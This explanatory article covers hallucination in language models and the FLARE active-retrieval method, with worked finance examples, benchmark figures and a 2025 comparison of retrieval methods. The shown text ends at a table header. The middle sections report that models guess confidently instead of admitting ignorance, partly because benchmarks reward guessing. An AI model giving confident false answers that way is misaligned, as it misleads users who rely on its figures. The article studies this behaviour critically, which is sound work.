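# Detecting and correcting hallucinations in language model output, with the FLARE retrieval method and its limits in finance

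## What a hallucination is and how models signal doubt

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a huge collection of documents, and it can then answer questions about most things people write about, including law, medicine and company accounts. Some of its answers are false. It may give a wrong birthday, cite a court case that never happened, or report a revenue figure that appears in no filing. Researchers call such statements hallucinations, and they read as smoothly as true ones.

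Many methods for detecting and correcting hallucinations look for signs of uncertainty in the model's own output. FLARE, a 2023 method, retrieves information whenever a draft sentence contains words to which the model assigned a low probability. Financial questions are demanding for these methods because a wrong figure can be expensive and looks no different from a correct one.

### Where token probabilities come from

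A model writes in tokens, which are pieces of text such as a short word, part of a longer word or a few digits. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which is split into D, EEP, SEE and K. This may help explain why several models miscounted the Ds in the word.

At every step the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities add up to 1. The software then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the answer.

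Suppose the text so far reads "Revenue in fiscal 2023 was $". The model might give 0.55 to "412", 0.20 to "398" and spread the remaining 0.25 over thousands of other tokens. The 0.55 is the token probability of "412". Few signs of doubt take less extra computation, since the model has to compute token probabilities anyway.

Token probability is also a crude signal of doubt. It measures how likely a piece of text is to come next, so a word can score low simply because "rose", "grew" and "increased" would all have fit. Worse, a model can assign a probability of 0.99 to a wrong figure and repeat it every time someone asks. A method that relies on output probabilities has almost no way to detect such errors.

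### Faithful to the document, or true

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" broadened. Early work on language processing used the word for text that departed from a source document. Once people began asking models questions with no document attached, the term spread to false claims about the world. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey of the field, counts as hallucination anything factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis. In this broad sense, a hallucination is a statement by a model that its source documents or the facts do not support.

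The "or" in that definition separates two standards, faithfulness and factuality. An answer is faithful if it agrees with the documents the model received, and factual if it agrees with the world. For example, a company might report revenue of $412 million in its 10-K, the annual report that US listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, then discover an accounting error months later and file an amended report that lowers the figure to $398 million. If an analyst then gives a model the original filing and asks for the year's revenue, the model may answer $412 million. That answer is faithful because it matches the filing, but it is factually wrong because the company has since corrected the figure.

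Suppose the model had answered $398 million because the amended figure was in its training data. That answer would be factual but unfaithful to the supplied filing, so a checker that compares answers with the filing would flag it as a hallucination. The checker's builder has to decide whether to test for factuality or faithfulness, and someone has to make sure the filing is current.

Kim and colleagues propose a narrower definition of "hallucination" that covers only confident errors. They exclude any response in which the model expresses uncertainty, whether it declines to answer or offers a hedged guess, because a hedge at least gives the reader a reason to check. Of the 24 first authors of hallucination papers they surveyed, 23 wanted this distinction, but only four had drawn it in their own work. When the team re-ran 14 published methods for detecting or mitigating hallucinations, the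 detectors flagged expressions of uncertainty more often than they flagged confident errors. A detector can therefore score well on a benchmark largely by flagging answers in which the model had already expressed uncertainty.

### Calibration

A probability's usefulness as a warning depends on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a weather forecaster. She is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance, and the same holds for every other percentage she gives. Calibration alone does not make her forecasts helpful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

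Language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, their first stage of training, because of the loss that pretraining minimises. This loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the text that actually occurred. If a model consistently gave too little probability to the strings it rated most likely, multiplying those probabilities by one constant, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would lower the loss. Because pretraining favours changes that lower the loss, it tends to remove miscalibration that is this simple to correct.

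The second stage, post-training, turns the predictor into an assistant, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Nothing in that process ensures that the model stays calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model's confidence tracked its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards. Nearly every model the public uses has gone through post-training, so answers to which a commercial chatbot assigns a probability of 0.9 may not be correct 90% of the time.

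### Why models guess

Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It still gave three different dates in three attempts: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (reading the day first, as the prompt had requested). All three were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

Part of the answer lies in pretraining. The paper compares writing a valid statement with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid, and proves that a pretrained model's errors on the two are linked:

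error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid responses ÷ erroneous responses) − miscalibration

For birthdays the two subtracted terms are small, because each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one and pretraining keeps miscalibration low. That leaves the error rate in judging, which is bound to be high for a fact that follows no pattern, because a date the model never saw looks as plausible as any other. A related result gives a rough minimum for the model's errors. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. A small company's lease liability in a particular quarter seems to be the same kind of fact, since it is recorded in one or two places and is hard to infer from anything else.

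Even so, a finished product need not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it combined a database of questions and answers with a calculator and responded "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that post-training has not taught models to give that response more often because the tests penalize it.

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, then guessing earns

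*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

points on average, and abstaining earns 0. A guess with a 5% chance of success still beats honesty. Over a whole test the difference adds up. Take two models that both know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on all 40, hits a quarter of them and scores 70, which puts it higher on the leaderboard with 30 false statements to its name. Kalai and colleagues went through ten popular benchmarks and found nine that gave no credit at all for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, and even there an admission of ignorance could score below a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

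Their remedy is to charge for mistakes and to state the price in the instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, and at *t* = 0.9 it costs 9. (For *t* = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1, the guesser in the example falls from 70 points to 40 and the model that abstained keeps its 60. An investment firm that would rather have nine blanks than one wrong figure is in effect working at *t* = 0.9, with models whose developers tuned them on tests where *t* was 0.

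The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it only shows which behaviour is rewarded. It doesn't show how much of a particular model's guessing comes from this incentive rather than from something else in its training.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a widely followed test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including business and law. At its launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set, dropping questions that had become too easy or were public, so scores from before and after are not comparable (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new version has 3,000 open-answer questions,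 which models must answer without tools such as web search (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*).

The figure that gets quoted is the "hallucination rate", and it is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. It measures the model's tendency to guess, and is usually much higher than the share of all answers that are wrong.

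Google's Gemini 4 Carbon shows the difference. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, it answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%. Out of every 100 questions it therefore missed 42, and it gave a wrong answer to 11% of those 42, which is about five. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and with it one can work out the missing entries for other models:

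| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | about 57% (derived) | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | about 65% (derived) | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer occasions to guess. OpenAI's newest models also tend to guess rather than decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra came second to Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it got right, so it must have answered more than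 12% of all questions wrongly.

A low rate doesn't prove that a model is knowledgeable either. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is third from the bottom on the firm's list at 8%, and a program that refused every question would score 0%.

Developers can probably change how often a model guesses. On the old question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall in this rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. The rate also varied with the effort setting, from 4% at medium to 11% at high for Gemini 4 Carbon. These results fit the view that incentives in training drive much of the guessing, but they don't prove it.

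### Giving the model the document

All of those rates describe recall from memory. A firm that wants a figure from a 10-K will usually give the model the 10-K, or the relevant part of it, and the standard way is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In ordinary RAG, software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, finds the few passages whose numbers are closest, and pastes them into the prompt above the question before the model writes its answer.

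Retrieval helps most with facts like a person's birthday, which the model no longer has to remember. But the search may return a filing that is from the wrong year or has been superseded, and the model may misread a table or answer from memory instead of using the retrieved text. The search also depends on a good query. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", or "Model Context Protocol", a standard for connecting models to tools. A model without that background might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

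Ordinary RAG searches once, before the model starts its answer, whether or not the model needs help. Adaptive retrieval methods decide whether to search, and active retrieval methods, such as FLARE, are adaptive methods that keep making that decision while the model writes the answer.

Errors will get through whatever the retrieval method, and a system can respond by detecting them, rectifying them or abstaining. Detecting means scoring or labelling all or part of an answer as hallucinated without changing the text. Rectifying means changing the answer, during or after writing, to remove the false statement. Abstaining means giving no answer. Lamba and colleagues similarly separate detection from repair, and they put changes to training data or training methods in a separate category, prevention. Detection usually has to come before repair, because a system that cannot tell which sentences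 are wrong will rewrite some of the right ones.

### Scoring a detector on 100 answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about company filings and gets 20 wrong. A detector then gives each answer a suspicion score of high, medium or low.

| Suspicion score | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 4 |
| Medium | 4 | 16 |
| Low | 4 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

If the firm flags only the high scores, it flags 16 answers, 12 of which are wrong. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 12/16, or 75%. Recall, the share of errors that the detector flagged, is 12/20, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of only 0.33, with a recall of 100% but a precision of 20%.

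Flagging the medium scores as well raises recall to 80% but cuts precision to 44%, since 20 of the 36 flags are false alarms. F1 drops to 0.57. A bank might still prefer this setting if a missed error costs far more than a few minutes of an analyst's time, but F1 does not account for that preference.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a cut-off. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, with ties counting as half. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the higher score in 1,152 pairs and ties in 352, so AUROC is (1,152 + 176) ÷ 1,600 = 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

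A detector can have a good AUROC and still serve its users poorly. Suppose the model improves until only 5 answers in 100 are wrong, while the detector behaves as before, catching 60% of wrong answers and falsely flagging 5% of right ones. AUROC is still 0.83, but precision at the high setting falls from 75% to about 39%, so most of the alarms an analyst investigates will be false. The detector also can't distinguish the four wrong answers in the bottom row of the table from the 60 right answers beside them. To catch those four, the firm would have to check every answer by hand or find a signal that this detector does not use.

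## How FLARE drafts a sentence and looks up what is doubtful

Ordinary RAG uses the user's question as its only search query. That works when the question names everything the answer needs, but a long answer often needs facts the question doesn't mention. For example, a request for a summary about Joe Biden doesn't mention where he studied or when he announced his presidential campaign, and a search for his name may miss both. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) used this example in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* to argue for searching while the model writes, but only when it lacks the knowledge it needs. In their method, FLARE (Forward-Looking Active REtrieval augmented generation), the model drafts its next sentence and software checks the draft for low-probability tokens. If it finds any, it uses the draft as the basis of a search query.

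The team tested FLARE on text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, without training it further. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, shows that the company shut text-davinci-003 down on 4 January 2024, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly. The list also gives a September 2026 shutdown date for the recommended replacement. FLARE needs the probability of every token, which also limited the choice of model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, an announcement from July 2023, listed token probabilities among the features still missing from its newer chat interface.

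FLARE is also the name of an unrelated financial benchmark, the Financial Language Understanding And PRediction Evaluation. *PIXIU* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this benchmark, which uses nine datasets to test models on tasks such as judging the sentiment of financial news and predicting stock movements. A score "on FLARE" in a finance paper probably refers to this benchmark.

### The loop

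FLARE writes an answer one sentence at a time:

1. Search with the user's question, and have the model write the first sentence with the results in its prompt.
2. Have the model draft the next sentence without any documents. The software lets it write 64 tokens, which is longer than most sentences, then keeps the first sentence and discards the rest.
3. Compare the probability of each token in the draft with a threshold θ (theta), a number between 0 and 1.
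4. If every token reaches θ, keep the draft. If any token falls short, turn the draft into a search query, put the retrieved documents in front of the question, and have the model write the sentence again.
5. Go back to step 2 until the answer is complete.

The decision in steps 3 and 4 can be written in two lines. Let *x* be the question, *y* the answer so far, *ŝ* the draft sentence and *D* the documents the search returns. LM(…) stands for the sentence the model writes when given the items in brackets.

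next sentence = *ŝ*, if every token of *ŝ* has a probability of at least θ

next sentence = LM(*D*, *x*, *y*), otherwise

The system never searches after the first sentence when θ is 0, and it searches for every sentence when θ is 1. Jiang and colleagues tried several values of θ on separate development questions and chose 0.8 for three of their four datasets and 0.4 for the other.

A single token below θ triggers a search, so long sentences will trigger more searches than short ones, even if the model is no less sure of its facts. If each token independently has a 95% chance of reaching θ, a 20-token sentence avoids a search 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20), and a 40-token sentence does so 13% of the time.

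Once FLARE has retrieved documents and rewritten a sentence, it accepts the new version without checking its probabilities. If the search returns last year's filing, the model may copy last year's figure and FLARE will move on to the next sentence. Each new search also replaces the documents from the one before, because text-davinci-003 could take in only a limited amount of text. The model can then no longer use a figure from the earlier documents unless it has already written that figure into its answer.

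### Turning a doubtful draft into a query

A draft can make a good query even when it is wrong, because it usually contains the right subject and the right kind of fact. But searching for the whole sentence also means searching for the wrong fact. In the team's example, the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", but he attended the University of Delaware. The search may return pages about Biden and Pennsylvania, which could lead the model to repeat its mistake.

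The risk is greater with a search engine that matches words. For most of their tests, Jiang and colleagues searched Wikipedia with BM25, a standard formula that scores a page by how often the query's words occur in it and gives rare words more weight. An incorrect name in the query therefore retrieves pages that contain that name.

The simpler of the two remedies is masking. FLARE deletes every token in the draft whose probability is below another threshold, β (beta), and searches with what remains. If the tokens in "the University of Pennsylvania" fall below β, the query becomes roughly "Joe Biden attended".

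The other remedy is to have a second model, gpt-3.5-turbo, write a question that each stretch of text below β would answer. Here it might write "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" If a draft contains several doubtful stretches, the software searches with each question and merges the results into one ranked list.

The team set β at 0.4 in its main tests. If θ is 0.8 and the least probable token in a draft has a probability of 0.6, the draft triggers a search because 0.6 is below θ. Masking doesn't remove the doubtful token, though, because 0.6 is above β, so it stays in the query.

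### An invented example with a revenue figure

Suppose an analyst asks how Norvale Tools, an invented company, performed in fiscal 2023. Its 10-K reports revenue of $398 million. The model has finished its first sentence and now drafts "Norvale's revenue rose to $412 million in fiscal 2023."

The table gives two invented sets of probabilities for this draft. The "unsure" column is for a model that saw little about Norvale in training. The "confident" column is for a model that saw dozens of news articles repeating a preliminary figure of $412 million. For simplicity, each word counts as one token.

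| Token | Unsure | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Norvale | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 's | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| revenue | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| rose | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| to | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| $ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 412 | **0.31** | 0.94 |
| million | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| in | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| fiscal | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 2023 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| full stop | 0.92 | 0.93 |

With θ at 0.8, the low-confidence draft triggers a search because "412" has a probability of only 0.31. Masking at β = 0.4 removes that token and leaves "Norvale's revenue rose to $ million in fiscal 2023". Question generation would instead produce a query like "What was Norvale's revenue in fiscal 2023?" Either query should find the right passage of the 10-K if the search covers company filings, and the model can then rewrite the sentence with $398 million.

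The confident draft contains the same error but passes the check. Its lowest probability is 0.86, for "rose", so FLARE keeps the sentence without searching, and the wrong figure goes into the answer with no warning.

A higher threshold would not help much. At θ = 0.95, the figure "412" would trigger a search, but so would five harmless tokens in the same draft, and FLARE would search for nearly every sentence. The query would also still contain "412", because masking at 0.4 removes only tokens with a probability below 0.4.

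Doubt about wording alone can also trigger a search, as it would here if "rose" had a probability of 0.45.

### Letting the model write its own search commands

Jiang and colleagues also tried a version in which the model writes its own search commands. They could not train text-davinci-003, which OpenAI offered only through its programming interface, so they put examples in the prompt. Some examples showed how to write a search command in square brackets, such as "Search(Ghana flag red meaning)" in the middle of a sentence about the colours of Ghana's flag. Others showed how to do the task, and the prompt ended with an instruction to combine the two skills. Whenever the model wrote a command, the software stopped the generation, ran the search and added the results to the prompt.

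In this version, the model wrote too few search commands, so the team added 2.0 to the score of the opening bracket that starts each command. They did this before the softmax step, which multiplied the odds of a bracket by *e*², or about 7.4. Too many commands disrupted the answer, so after each search the software deleted the command and blocked the bracket for the next few tokens.

On the team's main test, this version got 42.4% of the questions right and the version that checks token probabilities got 51.0%. The result applies to a 2023 model that was given only a few examples, and developers have since trained models to search.

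### Results on four tests

The main test, 2WikiMultihopQA, consists of questions that require two facts from Wikipedia. To answer "Why did the founder of Versus die?", a model has to identify the founder as Gianni Versace and then find out that he was shot. The question doesn't name Versace, so a search on the question alone may not find the page about his death. The model writes out its reasoning before the answer, so FLARE has sentences to check.

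Jiang and colleagues compared FLARE with several other methods of deciding when to search and how to word the query. They wrote their own versions of these methods and kept all other settings the same, which makes the comparison fair but means the scores are not those of the original systems. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the model's final answer was identical to the reference answer.

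| Method | When it searches | Query | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | Never | None | 28.2 |
| Previous sentence | Before every sentence | The last finished sentence | 39.0 |
| Single retrieval | Once, at the start | The user's question | 39.4 |
| Search commands | When the model writes a command | The model's own search terms | 42.4 |
| Previous window | Every 16 tokens | The last 16 tokens | 43.2 |
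| Question decomposition | When the model writes a sub-question | The sub-question | 47.8 |
| FLARE | When a draft token falls below θ | The masked draft | 51.0 |

FLARE did slightly better than question decomposition, the next-best method, without using its hand-written examples. Those examples show the model how to split this type of question into smaller ones, and someone has to write new examples for every new task.

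The team used at most 500 questions from each dataset to save money. A score near 50% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so FLARE's lead of 3.2 points over question decomposition may be partly luck. Its lead of 11.6 points over a single search is too large to explain that way.

Of the other datasets, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need some common sense, such as "Would a pear sink in water?" ASQA has ambiguous questions, and the model's answer should cover every reading. For example, the answer to "Where do the Philadelphia Eagles play their home games?" could be a city, a sports complex or a stadium. The team also ran ASQA with a hint about what was ambiguous. For WikiAsp, the model summarizes a topic under given headings, using the open web as its source. The scores in the table are exact match, except for WikiAsp's, which come from UniEval, an automatic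 measure of factual consistency.

| Dataset | No retrieval | Single retrieval | FLARE | FLARE's gain over single retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.2 | 39.4 | 51.0 | 11.6 |
| StrategyQA | 72.9 | 68.6 | 77.3 | 8.7 |
| ASQA with hint | 40.1 | 43.2 | 46.2 | 3.0 |
| ASQA | 33.8 | 40.0 | 41.3 | 1.3 |
| WikiAsp | 47.1 | 52.4 | 53.4 | 1.0 |

FLARE came first on every dataset, but its lead on ASQA and WikiAsp was small. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the open-ended answers these datasets require, which are harder to write and score. They say a two-step question has a definite goal that keeps the model's drafts on topic.

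On StrategyQA, the model did worse with a single search than with no search. The percentages correspond to 157 correct answers out of 229 with one search, 167 with none and 177 with FLARE. Differences of ten questions are weak evidence, but the pattern makes sense. A page about pears may describe orchards at length without mentioning density, and the model then has to reason around irrelevant text.

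Exact match is also limited as evidence about hallucination because it scores only the final answer. It doesn't measure how many false sentences passed the threshold or how many searches replaced a correct draft with a wrong one. The first independent re-test to compare FLARE with a wide range of other ways to decide when to retrieve came in 2025.

### Where the gains came from

FLARE changes both what the model searches for and when it searches. Further tests by Jiang and colleagues help separate the effects of these two changes, and suggest that what the model searched for mattered more on 2WikiMultihopQA.

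One experiment tested what the search query should contain by searching before every sentence and changing only the query. Exact match was 39.0 when the query was the previous sentence and 48.8 when it was a draft of the next one. The same change raised the score on ASQA with hints from 42.5 to 45.9. The previous sentence often concerns a different person or fact from the next one. For example, after writing that Versace founded Versus, the model needs a page about Versace's death, which that sentence doesn't mention.

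Using more of the earlier text as the search query didn't help. With a search every 16 tokens, exact match was about the same when the query was the last 32 tokens (43.6) as when it was the last 16 (43.2), and it fell to 39.0 when the query was the whole answer so far.

Masking raised FLARE's score a little further, from 48.8 with no masking to 49.8 with β at 0.2, 51.0 at 0.4 and 50.6 at 0.6. This fits the idea that a doubtful word can mislead the search, while heavy masking may remove something useful. Masking and question generation scored almost the same, with 45.7 and 46.2 on ASQA with hints and 53.4 each on WikiAsp. Masking takes less computation because it doesn't require a second model.

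To test when to search, the team varied θ from 0 to 1 and recorded how often the system searched. On 2WikiMultihopQA, exact match levelled off once the system searched for more than 60% of sentences, so further searches only added cost. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell once it searched for more than 50%, probably because irrelevant pages disrupted reasoning that was already sound. Across the datasets, searching for 40% to 80% of sentences usually worked well.

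The threshold therefore seems mainly to reduce the number of searches on two-step questions, and also to keep out unhelpful documents on common-sense questions. A firm that used FLARE would have to find its own θ by testing values on questions whose answers it already knew, and test again whenever it changed models.

### Where FLARE did not help, and what it costs

Jiang and colleagues found no significant gain from FLARE on two datasets, Wizard of Wikipedia and ELI5. Wizard of Wikipedia consists of conversations about factual topics, with replies averaging about 20 tokens. Replies that short rarely need several separate facts, so repeated searches add little. ELI5 consists of open-ended questions that call for in-depth answers. Ordinary single retrieval didn't help there either, and the team cites earlier research on how hard it is to ground such answers in documents and to score them.

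Many financial questions are more like the Wizard of Wikipedia case than the two-step questions on which FLARE did best. Answering "What was revenue in fiscal 2023?" requires one figure from one document, and an ordinary search on the question may be enough. FLARE is more useful for a request such as "Explain why the company's margins fell", where it may become clear only halfway through the answer that the cost of a particular acquisition is needed.

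The method also requires more work from the model than ordinary RAG. For a ten-sentence answer in which half the sentences trigger a search, the model writes ten drafts and five replacements, and the software runs at least five searches. Ordinary RAG would need one search and would write the answer once. Question generation adds another model call for each doubtful stretch.

Putting retrieved documents at the front of the prompt makes this worse. Software that runs language models normally stores intermediate results so that it does not have to process the same text twice. But a model interprets each token in light of everything before it, so when FLARE adds new documents, the stored results for the question and the answer so far are no longer valid, and the software has to process that text again. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model designed to process documents separately from the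 rest of the text could avoid this repetition.

FLARE also has no limit on the number of searches it runs, so an answer full of unfamiliar names could trigger one at every sentence. *AB-RAG* (2026), which proposes a retrieval method with a fixed budget, criticises FLARE for lacking a limit and for relying on token probability alone.

### Does a low probability mean missing knowledge?

FLARE assumes that a model gives low probabilities when it lacks the relevant knowledge and high ones when it has it. Jiang and colleagues based this on earlier findings that large language models tend to be well calibrated. But text-davinci-003 had gone through post-training, which can damage calibration.

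Newer research supports part of the assumption. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, October 2026) tested 16 open models on short factual questions. The models had from 270 million to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The paper measured uncertainty as entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is a token's probability and the sum runs over every token the model could write next. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

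In Llama 3.1 8B, the model studied most closely, entropy was highest at the first token of the answer and dropped sharply afterwards, because once a model has written "Par", it has few ways to continue other than "is". The entropy of the first token separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average over the whole answer, while the second and third tokens did much worse. Across the 16 models, the AUROC of first-token entropy ranged from 0.63 to 0.83. It therefore helps identify wrong answers, but even at the top of that range, a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower entropy than a randomly chosen right one about one time in six.

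The study casts more doubt on the idea that uncertainty means the model lacks the fact. Sok and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly, supplied the first token of the right answer and let the model finish. A model that lacked the fact should rarely be able to complete the answer from one token, but the cue corrected between 22% and 49% of the errors, depending on the model, and at least 40% in all but the three weakest models. These figures exclude questions with single-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer.

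A cue could also help a model that is guessing. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may say Paris without remembering the answer. The team gave four of the models two cues for each question, the correct start of the answer and the start of another question's answer. The second was matched for type (a city for a city, say) and for how probable the model had found it. The models continued the correct start with more confidence on 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. This suggests that they knew something about the answer, but the preference is modest, and part of the improvement probably came from the hint.

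Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with stronger models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that led up to it. By that measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts. But when the team asked about the facts in different ways, without giving the models a chance to reason first, they failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts reliably.

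For FLARE, the distinction between a missing fact and a failure to recall it may not matter much, because a search can help with both. Sok and colleagues tried to find the right start to an answer without outside help. They had Llama 3.1 8B complete an answer from each of 36 starting characters, then picked the best using the model's own probabilities. At least one of the 36 answers was right on 64% of the questions, but accuracy rose only from about 50% to 52%, because the model usually gave its original wrong start a higher probability. They conclude that choosing the right start will take evidence from outside the model, such as retrieved documents, though they did not test this.

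Financial facts may also differ from the ones in these experiments. Wikipedia is a standard part of training data, and its better-known facts probably appear in many other training documents too. A small company's lease liability may not appear in the training data at all. In that case, a low probability is more likely to mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, as FLARE assumes.

The evidence is also limited because Sok and colleagues studied short answers, whereas FLARE checks whole sentences. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) examined longer texts in which annotators had marked the false passages, and found that the first token of a false passage carried the strongest signal there too. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*. They collected 500 full-sentence answers from a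 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and located the point in each where the model committed to an answer. The highest-entropy token was at that exact point in only 20% of the sentences. The probability of the token the model wrote predicted errors poorly throughout, with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.62.

FLARE uses the lowest probability in a sentence rather than the probability at one position, so those figures don't measure its accuracy directly. But they suggest that many of its searches start from a word that has little to do with the fact in question, like "rose" in the Norvale example.

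High-probability errors are a more serious problem, because FLARE never looks them up. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed across several models and datasets that models can hallucinate with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. Yeom and colleagues found signs that instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, makes this worse as models grow. They looked at cases in which a model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.2 but began its response with a wrong token. In the Qwen models, the average probability of that wrong token rose from 0.31 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.57 at 72 billion. In versions without instruction tuning, it stayed at about 0.30 at every size.

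A wrong token with a probability of 0.57 would trigger a search at θ = 0.8, but not at the 0.4 that Jiang and colleagues used for StrategyQA. Because 0.57 is an average, some errors will have had much higher probabilities, and if the trend continues in larger models, any fixed threshold will miss more errors. For financial answers, researchers have begun to use the model's internal activations to detect confident errors instead.

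## A 2025 test of 35 ways to decide when to retrieve

FLARE's designers ran its first tests themselves, on a model that OpenAI has since shut down. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared FLARE with many more alternatives on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. The study tested eight published pipelines, including FLARE, and 27 general measures of uncertainty, such as the entropy of the tokens in a draft answer. Every method searched Wikipedia with BM25.

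The test used 500 questions from each of six standard datasets. Most questions in Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA need one fact, while those in 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue need two or more. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

### How the other pipelines decide

IRCoT, the simplest alternative to FLARE, has the model reason one sentence at a time and searches with each new sentence until the model reaches an answer. It doesn't check for low-probability tokens or any other sign of uncertainty.

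Su, Tang and colleagues (2024) designed DRAGIN to stop trivial words from triggering searches. It multiplies each token's entropy by its attention, the weight the model places on that token when it writes later ones, and ignores function words such as "the". A doubtful "rose" should therefore matter less if no later words depend on it. DRAGIN builds its query from the earlier words that the model weighted most heavily at the doubtful point, and the model continues from there instead of rewriting the sentence.

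SeaKR uses the model's internal activations instead of token probabilities. *SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the model writes its next step 20 times and software measures how much the activations at the end of each attempt differ. If they differ a lot, the software searches and keeps the passage that reduces the differences most.

Rowen, which accounts for three of the eight pipelines, runs a search when answers to a question disagree. One version asks the model the question in several wordings in English and Chinese, another compares the model's answers with those of a second model, and the third combines both checks.

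Adaptive-RAG chooses a retrieval strategy before the model writes anything. A small classifier reads the question and selects no search, one search or IRCoT's repeated searches.

### FLARE against two fixed rules

The baselines are never searching and always searching once with the user's question. Both need one model call per question. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and the last two columns give FLARE's average number of model calls per question.

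| Dataset | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | FLARE | FLARE's model calls | FLARE's searches |
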